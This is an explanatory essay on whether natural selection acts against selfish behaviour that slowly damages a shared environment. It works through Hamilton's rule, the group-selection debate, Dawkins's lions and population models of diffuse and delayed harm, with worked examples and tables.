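# Does natural selection work against selfish behaviour that slowly damages a shared environment?

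## Natural selection and the idea of the good of the species

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population because the individuals that carry them leave more or fewer offspring. Charles Darwin set it out in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and it is the standard explanation of why living things are so well suited to their ways of life. Many people also expect evolution to eventually stop a species from fouling its surroundings or eating its food faster than it grows back, since a species that destroys what it lives on will not last.

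That step is harder to justify than it looks, because selection mostly acts among individuals within a species. A habit can ruin everybody while still giving an advantage to the individual that has it. The question is therefore when, if ever, selection works against selfish behaviour that slowly damages a shared environment.

### What natural selection needs

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles. Individuals differ in body, physiology and behaviour (variation). Different kinds of individuals survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thinks this may be the most cited summary of the scheme.

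In a herd where some animals crop the grass down to the root and others leave a stubble that regrows, hard cropping spreads if calves inherit their mothers' way of grazing and the hard croppers raise more calves. Without any one of these conditions, it spreads only by chance, if at all. If all the animals graze alike, selection has nothing to act on. If they graze differently only because some had a hungry winter, the calves don't inherit the difference. The state of the pasture in fifty years' time is not part of the three principles, and it can affect selection only by changing how many offspring one kind of animal leaves compared with another.

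The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) defines fitness as the expected number of offspring. Only offspring that survive to breed count. Using the expected number excludes luck, so being killed by lightning does not make an animal less fit than its neighbour.

Whether a trait spreads depends on its fitness relative to rivals. Suppose the herd has 1,000 animals, 100 of them hard croppers, and count one parent per calf for simplicity. On good pasture, a restrained animal leaves 1 surviving calf on average and a hard cropper leaves 1.1. The next generation has 900 restrained animals and 110 hard croppers, whose share has risen from 10% to 10.9%. If the cropping has instead wrecked the pasture and halved every animal's fitness, to 0.5 and 0.55, the herd falls to 505 animals, but 55 of them are hard croppers, which is still 10.9%.

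If *p* is a type's share of the population, *w* its fitness and *W* the average fitness of the whole population, its share in the next generation is *p* × *w*/*W*. Damage that reduces everyone's fitness by the same proportion multiplies *w* and *W* by the same factor, which cancels out. The population can therefore shrink towards extinction without any change in the direction of selection. The biologist David Sloan Wilson (2024) reaches the same conclusion in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, where he argues that traits that give an individual an edge over others in its social group are often bad for the group or the species.

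### Selfishness without motives

Biologists classify social behaviour by its effect on fitness. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) uses a scheme from the British biologist W. D. Hamilton, in which a behaviour is selfish if it raises the fitness of the individual performing it (the actor) and lowers that of others. It is altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises that of others, mutually beneficial if it raises both, and spiteful if it lowers both.

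Biological altruism and selfishness don't depend on motives. The later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* points out that some of the most interesting altruists are insects, which presumably have no conscious thoughts. Plants have no intentions either, yet they can be as selfish as animals. In *The Solar Economy*, an excerpt from his book *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), the biologist Richard Dawkins asks why forest trees put so much wood into their trunks. A forest ten feet high would catch the same sunlight with much less wood. But in such a forest, an eleven-foot tree would shade its neighbours, and the benefit of the extra light would outweigh the burden of growing the extra foot. Its type would spread until every tree was eleven feet tall and the extra foot no longer brought any benefit. A twelve-foot tree would then have the advantage.

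West and colleagues insist that the definition of selfishness count gains and losses over the actor's whole lifetime, which matters for environmental damage. An animal that strips its own feeding ground in spring and starves there in autumn, before it has bred, has not behaved selfishly in this sense, because it has lowered its own fitness along with everyone else's.

A cost to the actor also means fewer offspring than it would otherwise have had, not fewer than its neighbour has. They give an example with groups of two, in which a cooperator bears a cost and produces three times that amount in benefits, which the pair splits evenly. If the cost is 0.2 and an animal in a pair without cooperators has a fitness of 1, the cooperator gets back 0.3 and ends at 1.1, while a partner that does nothing ends at 1.3. The cooperator does worse than its partner but better than if it had done nothing,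 and in a large population of such pairs cooperation spreads. Selection depends on fitness relative to the breeding population, of which the partner is only one member.

Restraint, meaning forgoing a private gain that would damage something shared, can leave an individual better off when few enough individuals share the resource. An animal that shares a patch of grass with one other gets back half of whatever it spares, compared with a thousandth if a thousand animals share the patch.

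### Relatives and Hamilton's rule

Selection can also favour restraint that never repays the actor, provided that the benefit goes to relatives. Hamilton showed how in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help its sister can spread through the sister's offspring, because she is likely to carry a copy of the same gene. His condition, now known as Hamilton's rule, is

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the actor, *b* the benefit to the recipient, both in offspring, and *r* the relatedness between them. Relatedness measures how much more likely than a random member of the population the recipient is to carry the actor's genes. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 0 for a random stranger.

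Suppose an animal leaves some food uneaten and so raises one fewer offspring, while the animals that find the food raise three more between them. If those animals are its full siblings, *rb* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one offspring lost, so selection favours leaving the food. If they are its cousins, *rb* is only 3/8, and selection favours eating the food.

The rule also applies to harm. An animal that gains one offspring by eating the food, but leaves its siblings with three fewer, spreads its genes less well than one that holds back. If the animals harmed were unrelated to it, even a loss of three hundred offspring would not change how well it spread its genes. Relatives need not recognise each other for this to work. As West and colleagues explain, it can be enough that the young settle close to where they were born, so that neighbours tend to be kin. But relatedness is measured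 against the population average, so when harm spreads evenly over the entire population, the average relatedness between the animal causing it and those harmed is about zero.

### "For the good of the species"

For much of the twentieth century, many biologists explained an animal's behaviour by its usefulness to the species, without always asking how selection could have produced it.

Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, explained aggression in this way in a well-known 1963 book. *Konrad Lorenz, Charles Darwin e os efeitos da agressividade* (Castilho, 2019) quotes a passage in which Lorenz notes the danger that too dense a population will exhaust all the food in one part of its habitat. Mutual repulsion between members of the species removes this danger by spacing them out, and Lorenz counted this as aggression's contribution to preserving the species. He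 held this view even though he knew, and says in the same book, that Darwin's struggle for existence is first of all a competition between close relatives.

The British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards went further in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He thought that animals compete for territory or rank instead of directly for food, and that these conventions keep numbers below the level at which the food supply would suffer. Unlike many who wrote about the good of the species, he proposed a mechanism. As West and colleagues summarise it, groups whose members breed as fast as possible exhaust their resources and die out, while groups whose members hold back survive, so restraint spreads. Theoretical work and field studies soon led most biologists to reject this version of the idea.

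The American biologist George C. Williams made the most lasting objection in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He argued that a trait can benefit a group without having evolved because of that benefit. *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober and his co-author Wilson, returns to two of his examples. Earthworms improve the soil, but their gut evolved because it feeds them, and the better soil is a side effect. Flying fish survive because they fall back into the water, but falling did not evolve by selection, since there were never any weightless fish for them to outcompete. Sober and Wilson count a trait as an adaptation for some effect only if it evolved because it had that effect. From this they derive what they call Williams' Principle, that an adaptation at any level, individual or group, requires selection at that level. Their support for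 the principle carries some weight because they disagree with Williams about how much selection between groups has achieved. They think both camps should accept it, but complain that several later biologists in Williams's own tradition have defined individual adaptation in a way that contradicts it.

Williams also gave the example of a fox that runs along its own tracks in the snow and flattens them into an easy path. Paws inevitably flatten snow. Dawkins (2018), in *Foxes in the Show*, a foreword to Williams's book, adds that selection could broaden foxes' paws for flattening snow, but only if the path benefited the broad-pawed fox and its family, for instance because it lay inside that fox's own territory. A path that benefited foxes in general would give a broad-pawed fox no advantage over its rivals.

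Individual advantage can explain the spacing that Lorenz described. An animal that drives others off its feeding ground keeps the food for itself and its young, which is enough for selection to favour the behaviour. The species' food may last longer as a result, but this is a side effect that selection does not preserve for its own sake. If a new way of feeding benefits individuals more but exhausts the food, the earlier benefit to the species will not stop it from spreading.

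### The planner and the lions

In *The Greatest Show on Earth*, Dawkins uses a thought experiment to argue against the "prudent predator", the idea that wild predators take care not to exhaust their prey. He writes that a planner concerned for the welfare of all the animals could work out a sensible hunting policy for lions. The lions would keep to a quota for each species of antelope, spare pregnant females and young adults, and leave rare species alone.

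Suppose that most of the lions in an area somehow keep to such limits, and then a mutation makes one lion take as much prey as it can, even at the risk of wiping the prey out. That lion eats better than the others and leaves more cubs, which inherit the habit. According to Dawkins, the restraint disappears within a few generations.

If every lion over-hunts, all of them end up worse off, including the greediest, and if the prey die out, the lions will too. Dawkins argues that selection will not prevent this, because it has no foresight and cannot act on a disaster that has not happened yet. It goes on favouring the most competitive individuals, he writes, "right up to the moment when the last one dies". Selection can therefore drive a population extinct, a possibility biologists have also modelled mathematically.

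His trees and his lions come to different ends. The trees stop growing at the height where adding more trunk would harm a tree more than the extra light would benefit it. Each tree bears all the harm from its own extra growth, and this limits its height. The forest is wasteful but it survives. A lion that makes one kill too many bears almost none of the harm itself, because the loss of the antelope is shared among all the lions in the area.

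Dawkins offers no data, and his result depends on how he sets up the case. His lions all hunt the same herds, and he doesn't say how they are related. Real lionesses live in prides with their sisters and daughters and defend a territory, so some of the loss from over-hunting would fall on the hunter and her kin, which counts against over-hunting under Hamilton's rule. Dawkins also writes, without qualification, that natural selection doesn't choose between rival groups. Williams's position was weaker. By Dawkins's own later account, Williams accepted that selection between groups could happen in theory but doubted that it mattered in practice. Sober and Wilson think it sometimes matters a good deal.

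Even so, the planner was wrong to assume that selection *must* prevent such behaviour, as the lions show. Antelopes have been evolving too and are good at getting away, so their survival doesn't show that lions hunt prudently.

By contrast, Dawkins describes human fisheries, where governments set quotas, fix the mesh size of nets and send gunboats after trawlers that break the rules. The blogger Milan, in *Natural selection and species self-destruction*, calls this a terrible example, given what industrial fishing has done to the sea, but agrees with Dawkins that people can plan and that nothing in evolution guarantees they will.

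### Slow harm, diffuse harm and who might pay

The lions' case is common because environmental damage is often diffuse and slow. Harm is diffuse when it spreads over so many individuals that the one who causes it bears almost none of it. If a grazer that crops hard gains 0.1 of a calf by destroying grass worth five calves to a herd of 1,000, its own share of the loss is 0.005 of a calf, a twentieth of what it gained. Harm is slow when it falls mainly on later generations. Whether a delay is long therefore depends on the organism's generation time, so ten days is long for a bacterium that divides every hour, while ten years is short for a redwood.

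Selection can act against such behaviour only if the damage harms those that cause it more than it harms rivals that don't. This could happen in several ways. The individual may suffer from its own damage while it is still breeding, like an animal that fouls its own burrow. Its relatives, which carry copies of its genes, may suffer. Its group may shrink or die out while colonists from more restrained groups take over its territory. Or its species may be more likely to go extinct, or less likely to split into new species, than species that do less damage.

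## Why harm shared by everyone does not hold back those who cause it

Suppose a large population contains restrained and selfish animals, and *p* is the proportion that are selfish. Selfish animals damage a resource that the whole population lives on, which lowers every animal's fitness by 0.5*p*. Each selfish animal also gains 0.05 in fitness from its own behaviour. A restrained animal then has a fitness of 1 − 0.5*p*, and a selfish one has 1.05 − 0.5*p*.

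| Selfish share | Restrained | Selfish | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0% | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.955 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.595 |
| near 100% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The selfish type's fitness is 0.05 higher than the other type's in every row, so its share of the population rises every generation. That share takes about 140 generations to go from 1% to 99%, while average fitness falls from 1 to about 0.55.

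As with the wrecked pasture earlier, the harm doesn't slow this down, because it cancels out:

(1.05 − 0.5*p*) − (1 − 0.5*p*) = 0.05

The result would be the same with 0.9 or 0.01 in place of 0.5. If anything, the harm speeds up the spread of selfish behaviour, because a lead of 0.05 is 5% of a restrained rival's fitness at the start but 10% by the end, when the rival's fitness has halved.

*Evolutionary principles and synthetic biology* describes the same process in a virus that infects bacteria. Engineers gave the virus a gene for an enzyme that dissolves the protective layer around its hosts. Every virus nearby can then infect more easily, including those that don't use resources to make the enzyme. The paper predicts that these non-producers will keep outgrowing the producers even as the benefit collapses, because both kinds get an equal share of whatever is left.

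### The sex ratio and the "Frodo gene"

Benefits shared by a whole species, like shared harms, do not affect which of its members out-reproduce the others. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the sex ratio to illustrate this in *Evolving to Extinction*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. One male can father the young of many females, so a species with few males would multiply faster. Yudkowsky compares a group in which each mother has two sons and two daughters with one in which each has one son and three daughters. The group with more daughters has 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren.

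But every child has one father and one mother, so with three females to each male, the average son has three times as many young as the average daughter. If each female has four young, each male has twelve. A mother with three daughters and one son then has 24 grandchildren, 12 through her daughters and 12 through her son, while a mother with four sons has 48. Genes for bearing sons therefore spread until sons no longer bring more grandchildren than daughters. The population then grows more slowly, but this holds back mothers of sons and mothers of daughters alike.

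The reasoning is sound, and biologists have used it since R. A. Fisher set it out in 1930. Strictly, selection equalises the total resources parents put into each sex, so if a son takes half as much to raise as a daughter, it favours twice as many sons. The argument holds only if males compete for mates across the whole population. This is not so in some tiny wasps, where a few mothers lay their eggs in one fruit and the young mate there before they leave. A mother's extra sons then compete mostly with their brothers, so she bears much of the harm they cause, and these wasps produce mostly daughters.

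The near-even ratio of boys to girls at birth is too little evidence for Yudkowsky's further conclusion that individual selection overwhelms group selection in humans. Men make X-carrying and Y-carrying sperm in about equal numbers, which would give a roughly even ratio even if selection on the ratio were weak. Evidence about selection on one trait is also weak evidence about selection on others.

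Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" that makes its bearer die to save the entire species from extinction. He argues that the gene would become rarer with each disaster until it vanished, and that the species would go extinct soon after. Suppose that 100 animals in a population of 1,000 carry the gene and one of them dies to save the rest. That leaves 99 carriers among 999 animals, so their share falls from 10% to 9.9%. Without the sacrifice, carriers and non-carriers would all have died, so the rescue gives the gene no advantage over the alternative.

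So Yudkowsky is right that selection acts against the gene, but how quickly depends on how many carriers die. If they all sacrifice themselves, the gene is gone after one disaster. If only one needs to die, selection against the gene can be negligible. In a population of a million, half of them carriers, chance alone typically changes the number of carriers by about 500 from one generation to the next, far more than the loss of a single animal. Still, nothing would favour the gene, so it could have become common only by luck, and selection would not remove mutations that disabled it.

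The argument also holds only if the rescue reaches everybody. If disasters struck separate groups and only groups with a carrier survived, the gene could become more common through selection between groups.

### Confining the harm to small groups

Now let the animals live in random groups of *n*, with each group suffering only the damage that its own members do, while their young still compete for places across the whole population. One selfish animal does 0.5 of damage in total, as before, and each member of its group bears 0.5/*n* of it, including the animal itself. Because the groups form at random, a selfish animal's companions are on average no more selfish than anyone else's, so the harm that they do drops out again. The net gain from selfishness is

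0.05 − 0.5/*n*

The gain minus the loss is −0.075 in a group of 4, so selfishness dies out, and +0.04 in a group of 50, so it spreads. The gain and the loss are equal in a group of 10.

*The evolution of cooperation and altruism* (Lehmann and Keller, 2006) gives the general condition for help among unrelated animals as *fB* > *C*, where *B* is the total benefit, *C* is what the helper loses by helping, and *f* is the fraction of the benefit that returns to the helper. If a group shares the benefit equally, *f* is one divided by the group's size. Here, an animal that shows restraint loses 0.05 and spares the group 0.5, so the condition holds only in groups of fewer than 10, the same limit as before.

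A lone selfish animal in a group of four ends with a fitness of 0.925, and its three companions end with 0.875 each. As in the pairs that West and colleagues describe, doing better than its companions isn't enough, because animals in groups with no selfish members have a fitness of 1.

The limit is sharp in this simple model. In groups of 11, selfishness takes over even though its net gain is only 0.0045, and everyone ends up at 0.55.

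Relatedness raises the limit. If *r* is the average relatedness between an animal and its companions, Hamilton's rule adds the harm to them, weighted by *r*, to the harm that the animal does itself. Selfishness loses when

0.5 × [1/*n* + *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*] > 0.05

The expression in square brackets is an animal's relatedness to its whole group, itself included, as Foster explains in *Diminishing returns in social evolution* (2004). Here it must exceed 0.1 for selection to work against selfishness. If the animals are unrelated, the group must have fewer than 10 members. This limit rises to 19 when *r* = 0.05 and to 46 when *r* = 0.08. Once *r* reaches 0.1, selection works against selfishness in a group of any size, so first cousins, at 1/8, would be close enough. Very large groups of such close relatives are uncommon, except where a few individuals produce all the young, as in many insect colonies.

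Real behaviour comes in degrees, and Frank (2010), in *Demography and the tragedy of the commons*, treats it that way. If an animal competes at level *x* and its group at an average level *y*, both between 0 and 1, the group produces 1 − *y* and the animal's share is proportional to *x*/*y*. Its fitness is therefore

(*x*/*y*)(1 − *y*)

When everyone competes at the same level *z*, an animal that competes slightly harder gains (1 − *z*)/*z* and loses *R*/*z* per unit of extra effort, where *R* is its relatedness to the whole group, itself included. The gain equals the loss when 1 − *z* = *R*, and the group then produces a fraction *R* of what it could. In a group of *n* unrelated animals, *R* is 1/*n*, so pairs waste half of their potential and groups of ten waste nine-tenths.

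Making competition more destructive doesn't necessarily reduce the total loss to the group. In Foster's version of the model, if each act of competition does twice as much damage, selection halves the amount of competition, so the total loss stays the same.

All these calculations leave out competition among neighbours, because they assume that a group with a healthy pasture can send more young into the wider population. Suppose instead that every group of four fills exactly four places in the next generation with its own young, however badly it has fed. The selfish animal, with a fitness of 0.925, and its three companions, each with 0.875, divide those places in proportion to their fitness, so the selfish animal gets 26% of them rather than 25%. The shared harm cancels out again, this time within the group, however closely its members are related.

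Lehmann and Keller therefore look at whether animals are more closely related to those they help than to those they compete with. Restraint regains some of its advantage if a patch in good condition can support more animals or makes the group less likely to die out.

### Private costs

In the first example, a shared harm of 0.5 did nothing to stop selfishness. A harm of 0.06 that fell only on the selfish animal would have stopped it, because 0.06 is more than the gain of 0.05. Such a harm could be an injury from fighting over food, or a poison that builds up in the body of the animal that releases it.

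The private gain from taking more may also run out. Foster's main example is the vampire bat, which feeds hungry neighbours in its roost. A gorged bat can't use all its blood efficiently, so giving some away brings its own starvation only slightly closer. About 18% of bats fail to feed on a given night, so the others need to give up only a small part of their meals. With these figures, Foster's model predicts that sharing will be close to ideal once relatedness exceeds about 0.05, and average relatedness in real roosts is 0.08 to 0.1. Foster calls the model simplistic. It uses the time a bat has left before starving as a stand-in for reproduction, and it assumes that bats don't choose whom to feed.

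He concludes from cases like this that competition will often do only minor damage to social life. That may be right for small or related groups, but not for harm spread across a whole population. In the same model, a group of unrelated individuals ends up with no cooperation if competing harder brings any return, however small. Selfishness in such a group stays below the maximum only if taking more eventually brings no gain or harms the taker.

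### Policing

Other animals can also put a selfish individual at a disadvantage. Frank modelled this in the 1990s, building on earlier suggestions that when group members suppress competition among themselves, an individual can do better only by making the whole group more productive.

The best evidence comes from insects. Honeybee workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers police this by eating the eggs, and at most about one worker in a thousand has active ovaries. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared ten species, including social wasps and the honeybee, and found that a smaller proportion of workers lay eggs in species where policing is more effective. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that policing removes the gain from laying.

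Policing has a free-rider problem too, because those who do it share the benefit with those who don't. *The evolution of competition and policing* (Brandvain and Wade, 2007) shows that selection within groups works against policing that requires a sacrifice, just as it works against other sacrifices. If an animal in the earlier example gives up 0.01 to prevent one selfish neighbour's damage of 0.5, it gets back 0.5/*n*, so among unrelated animals it benefits from policing only in groups of fewer than 50. That is five times the limit for restraint itself, but far below a population of thousands. Lehmann and Keller also point out that many models of punishment assume that offenders can't retaliate.

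Honeybee workers have a more direct incentive to eat eggs laid by other workers. Their queen mates with many males, so a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and eating the other workers' eggs leaves more food for closer kin. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* also stresses the harm to the colony when workers reproduce, which earlier work had neglected.

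### Genes that tie cheating to a loss

A selfish mutation can also harm its carrier. When food runs out, the single-celled amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* gather into a cluster. Some die to form a stalk, which holds up the others as spores. A cell that ignored the chemical signal to become stalk should have a better chance of becoming a spore. Foster, Shaulsky and colleagues (2004), in *Pleiotropy as a mechanism to stabilize cooperation*, tested this with cells that lacked *dimA*, a gene needed to respond to the signal. In clusters with normal cells, the mutants failed to become spores, and this disadvantage outweighed the benefit of avoiding the stalk.

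Biologists disagree about how well pleiotropy, a gene's influence on several traits, protects cooperation. Dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018), in *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, argue that it does so only if the link between the traits cannot evolve. Otherwise, a mutation that separates the two effects lets a cell cheat without suffering the linked harm, and the mutation spreads. Queller (2019), in *Pleiotropy and synergistic cooperation*, accepts that such links may not last. But he argues that when cooperation works better the more individuals take part, a temporary link can make it common enough for selection to favour it without the link.

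Bentley, Yates and colleagues think the 2018 model didn't let groups live long enough (*Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups*, 2022). They simulated groups that each grow from a single cell. Without a link, mutant cheaters made up a quarter of a group by about day 25. With a link of medium strength this took until about day 40, and with a complete link it didn't happen within 50 days. Groups with the link kept working longer and founded more new groups, so the link spread. This answers the objection for organisms that live in such groups, but a single well-mixed population has no groups to compete in this way.

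The slime mould also provides a test of the group-size limit. Belcher, Madgwick and colleagues (2022), in *Developmental constraints enforce altruism and avert the tragedy of the commons*, mixed equal numbers of cells from up to 20 wild strains. In a mixture of *N* strains, each strain's relatedness to the group is 1/*N*. From mixtures of three strains, they estimated that the benefit of building the stalk is about twelve times the sacrifice it requires. Strains should therefore stop contributing in mixtures of more than about ten strains, where their relatedness falls below about 0.1.

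Contributions fell as the number of strains rose, and more stalks collapsed, but the cells never stopped building them. Future spore cells release substances that turn other cells into stalk, and future stalk cells break these substances down. When too few cells are becoming stalk, the substances build up and convert some of the future spore cells. In the mixtures tested for this, 29% of cells showed signs of switching, compared with about 4% in single-strain clusters. Belcher and colleagues think the mechanism evolved to correct mistakes in single-strain clusters, where there is no conflict, and limits cheating only as a side effect.

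## Why harm that arrives late is mostly invisible to selection

In the calculations so far, the damage harmed the generation that caused it. Suppose instead that hard cropping thins the soil so slowly that the grass begins to fail only after 100 generations. If hard croppers have a 5% advantage until then, they go from 1% of the herd to 57% before any animal goes hungry. The grass then fails for the descendants of hard croppers and restrained animals alike, so the harm cancels out as before.

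Selection could act on the late damage only if the animals that suffered it were more likely than average to carry the genes that caused it. If the soil were thin only where the hard croppers' descendants grazed, those descendants would leave fewer calves than the rest of the herd, and hard cropping would become rarer. This would take no foresight, because selection would act when the damage arrived.

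Lehtonen and Otsuka (2023) make the same point in general terms in *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective*. Unless kinship links generations, selection acts anew in each altered environment, regardless of the long-term effects, and competition often ruins what everyone depends on.

Dawkins introduced the term "extended phenotype" for a gene's effects outside the body that carries it, such as a beaver's dam. Many of these effects outlast the animal. Whether selection can shape their later consequences depends on who is living where those consequences occur.

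### Damage that stays near home

Lehmann (2007), in *The evolution of trans-generational altruism*, worked out how strong the link must be. The model has a very large number of patches, each with *N* adults that reproduce and then die. Each young animal moves to another patch with probability *m*. The young in each patch then compete until *N* remain as adults, so the population size stays constant.

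An act of helping reduces the actor's own offspring by *C*, counted before the young compete. It gives the animals in the actor's patch *B*₀ extra offspring between them in the same generation, *B*₁ in the next, and so on. The act spreads if

*B*₀/*N* + *B*₁(1 − *m*)/*N* + *B*₂(1 − *m*)²/*N* + … > *C*

Each later benefit is weighted by the chance that it goes to the actor's own descendants. A gene in the patch *t* generations later has stayed there the whole time with probability (1 − *m*)<sup>*t*</sup>, and in that case it came from the actor with probability 1/*N*. Harm is weighted in the same way. If *C* is what the actor gains from a selfish act and the *B*s are what its patch loses, selection works against the act when the sum of the weighted losses exceeds *C*.

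Other relatives in the patch make no difference. They compete for the *N* places, and in this model the extra competition exactly cancels the benefit of helping them. Peter Taylor had shown this in 1992 for help within a single generation. When the help reaches later generations, competition cancels only part of the benefit. An animal that helps its neighbours raise more young creates rivals for its own young, but by the time its descendants benefit from a better patch, its own young have already won or lost their places.

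The weights in the sum shrink with time because descendants move away. The table shows, for groups of ten, how far a harm must exceed the private gain before selection works against the behaviour that causes it.

| Delay in generations | 10% of young leave | 50% of young leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 11 times | 20 times |
| 10 | 29 times | 10,240 times |
| 20 | 82 times | 10 million times |
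| 50 | 1,940 times | 10¹⁶ times |

Lehmann shows that if males and females leave equally often, an animal's relatedness to the patch's later residents falls by the fraction *m* each generation. It doesn't fall by half, even though an animal passes on only half its genes to each of its young, because both parents may come from the same patch and carry copies of the same gene.

Damage that begins at once and then lingers is easier to select against, because the harms add up. If a fraction *λ* of the damage remains from one generation to the next, the whole sum comes to

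*B*₀/(*N*[1 − *λ*(1 − *m*)])

In the previous section, a selfish animal gained 0.05 and did 0.5 of damage, and selection worked against it only in groups of fewer than 10. If 90% of the damage remains each generation and 10% of the young leave, selection works against it in groups of up to 52. If half of the young leave, the limit is 18. If they all leave, the lingering damage has no effect on selection, which again works against the animal only in groups of fewer than 10.

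Selection works against lasting damage when most young stay in their patch but some leave, because a healthy patch can then send more young into other patches than a damaged one. If no young leave, the later effects cancel out completely, as the shared harm did in the groups of four that filled every place with their own young. A whole population living in one place resembles a patch that no young leave.

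Lehmann suggests that this kind of selection may operate in *Pseudomyrmex* ants, which live on acacia trees. The idea is plausible but untested. The ants attack plant-eating animals and clear away competing plants, and the acacia provides food and chambers to live in. An ant that did less of this work might gain in the short term, but it would weaken the tree and so harm relatives that lived there later.

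### Leaving food for later generations

That model takes the size of each later effect as given. *The adaptive dynamics of niche constructing traits in spatially subdivided populations* (Lehmann, 2008) derives it from how a resource, such as water or nitrogen, is used up and renewed. Animals live in patches along a line, feed over a home range that spans several patches, and have more offspring the more they consume. The resource renews itself at a steady rate, and some of it disappears naturally. A mutant that consumes slightly less has fewer offspring but leaves more for whoever feeds there later.

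Restraint cannot evolve in this model if leaving a unit of food now means only one more unit later. The animal loses the whole unit, while its descendants get only part of it, because some disappears and some goes to strangers. There has to be a surplus, and in the model it arises when feeding also slows renewal, as when a grazing animal damages the roots. The ratio of the cost of restraint to its total benefit is

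*E*/(*E* + *rg*)

where *E* is the amount of the resource, *r* its rate of renewal and *g* the degree to which feeding interferes with renewal. When *g* is zero, the ratio is 1, and selection increases consumption until the resource is gone. When *g* is larger, the ratio falls and restraint can evolve.

The food an animal spares often doesn't benefit its descendants. If young animals travel far before settling, the food left behind is less likely to feed the descendants of the animal that spared it. If home ranges are wide, more strangers share it. Dawkins's lions, which all hunted the same herds, are an extreme case. If the resource disappears quickly anyway, little of what an animal spares will last. In a population with no spatial structure, Lehmann finds that consumption evolves towards the point where the resource is exhausted.

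The model shows that a slow-growing resource need not favour restraint. Slow renewal gives later generations more to lose, but this loss affects selection only through the actor's descendants. A limitation of the model is that it keeps the number of animals constant, so even a population that uses up its resource does not starve.

### Where the genes go and where the pollutant goes

Many pollutants drift away from where an animal leaves them, and they may travel further than the animal's young or less far. Mullon, Peña and Lehmann (2024) therefore track the movement of pollutants and young separately in *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*.

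Their model has *D* patches, each with *N* adults. The patches form a ring, or a grid whose opposite edges join, so no patch is on the edge. The probability that a young animal settles at a given distance from home is fixed. Each patch also contains a lasting resource or pollutant, and the animals' behaviour changes how much of it there is. Part of it decays each generation, and the rest may move to other patches, with probabilities separate from those for the animals.

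Now suppose that one animal slightly increases what it adds to its patch. Two numbers describe what follows for patch *k* after *t* generations. The first, *e*(*k*, *t*), is how much the animal has changed the environment there. The second, *κ*(*k*, *t*), is the scaled relatedness of the animals living there, meaning how much a gain to one of them counts compared with an equal gain to the actor, once competition among relatives is taken into account. Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives

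*K* = sum of *e*(*k*, *t*) × *κ*(*k*, *t*) over all patches and all future generations

Selection on these later effects favours improving the environment if *K* is positive and damaging it if *K* is negative. If *K* is zero, later effects have no influence on the direction of selection, even if the animals' survival depends on the environment. *K* leaves out what the actor itself gains or loses by its behaviour, so when *K* is zero, any private gain is enough for a damaging trait to spread.

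The simplest version uses the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model in which all adults die after reproducing. Scaled relatedness in later generations is then

*κ*(*k*, *t*) = *D* × [*p*(*k*, *t*) − 1/*D*]/(*DN* − 1)

where *p*(*k*, *t*) is the probability that a gene descending from the actor is in patch *k* after *t* generations. If genes spread evenly, *p* would be 1/*D* everywhere. Scaled relatedness is positive in patches that hold more than this share of the actor's descendants and negative in patches that hold less. With very many patches, 1/*D* is close to zero and the formula reduces to *p*/*N*, which is the weight in Lehmann's earlier models.

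As an illustration, take four patches of ten adults. After one generation, 70% of an animal's descendants are in its home patch and 10% are in each of the others. Scaled relatedness is then 4 × 0.45/39, or 0.046, at home and 4 × (−0.15)/39, or −0.015, in each of the other patches. If a pollutant lasts for just one generation, its effect on selection depends on where it goes:

| Movement of the pollutant | Share at home | Share in each other patch | Effect × scaled relatedness, summed |
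|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 100% | 0% | 0.046 |
| Spreads evenly | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Mostly drifts away | 10% | 30% | −0.009 |

Selection works against releasing the pollutant in the first case and favours it in the last, although the total amount is the same.

The zero in the middle row can be derived from the formula of Mullon and colleagues without using these particular numbers. Suppose first that the descendants mix evenly over all the patches, so that *p*(*k*, *t*) = 1/*D* everywhere from the first generation on. The expression in square brackets is then 1/*D* − 1/*D* = 0, so scaled relatedness is zero in every patch. *K* is therefore zero wherever the pollutant goes and however much harm it does. Lehmann had already found that effects on later generations have no influence on selection when dispersal is uniform.

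Suppose next that the descendants stay close to home but the pollutant spreads evenly. Then *e*(*k*, *t*) is the same in every patch in any one generation, and *K* depends on the sum of scaled relatedness over all the patches. The descendants must be somewhere, so the *D* values of *p* add up to 1. The *D* values of 1/*D* also add up to 1. The sum is therefore

*D* × (1 − 1)/(*DN* − 1) = 0

This is true in every generation, so *K* is again zero. The behaviour harms the actor's descendants, but it harms everyone else's just as much. The result also holds for animals whose adults live longer than one season, because an even spread makes *K* zero in Mullon and colleagues' more general formula too.

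Real mixing takes time, and *K* includes any unevenness in the meantime. Selection could still act against animals that release a gas if the gas lingers near its source for a generation before spreading. But their descendants spread too. In the four-patch example, if the young keep dispersing in the same way, the home patch holds 70% of an animal's descendants after one generation, 31% after five and 25.5% after ten, compared with 25% under even mixing. Harm that first appears after ten generations therefore has almost no effect on selection, even if it is confined to the home patch.

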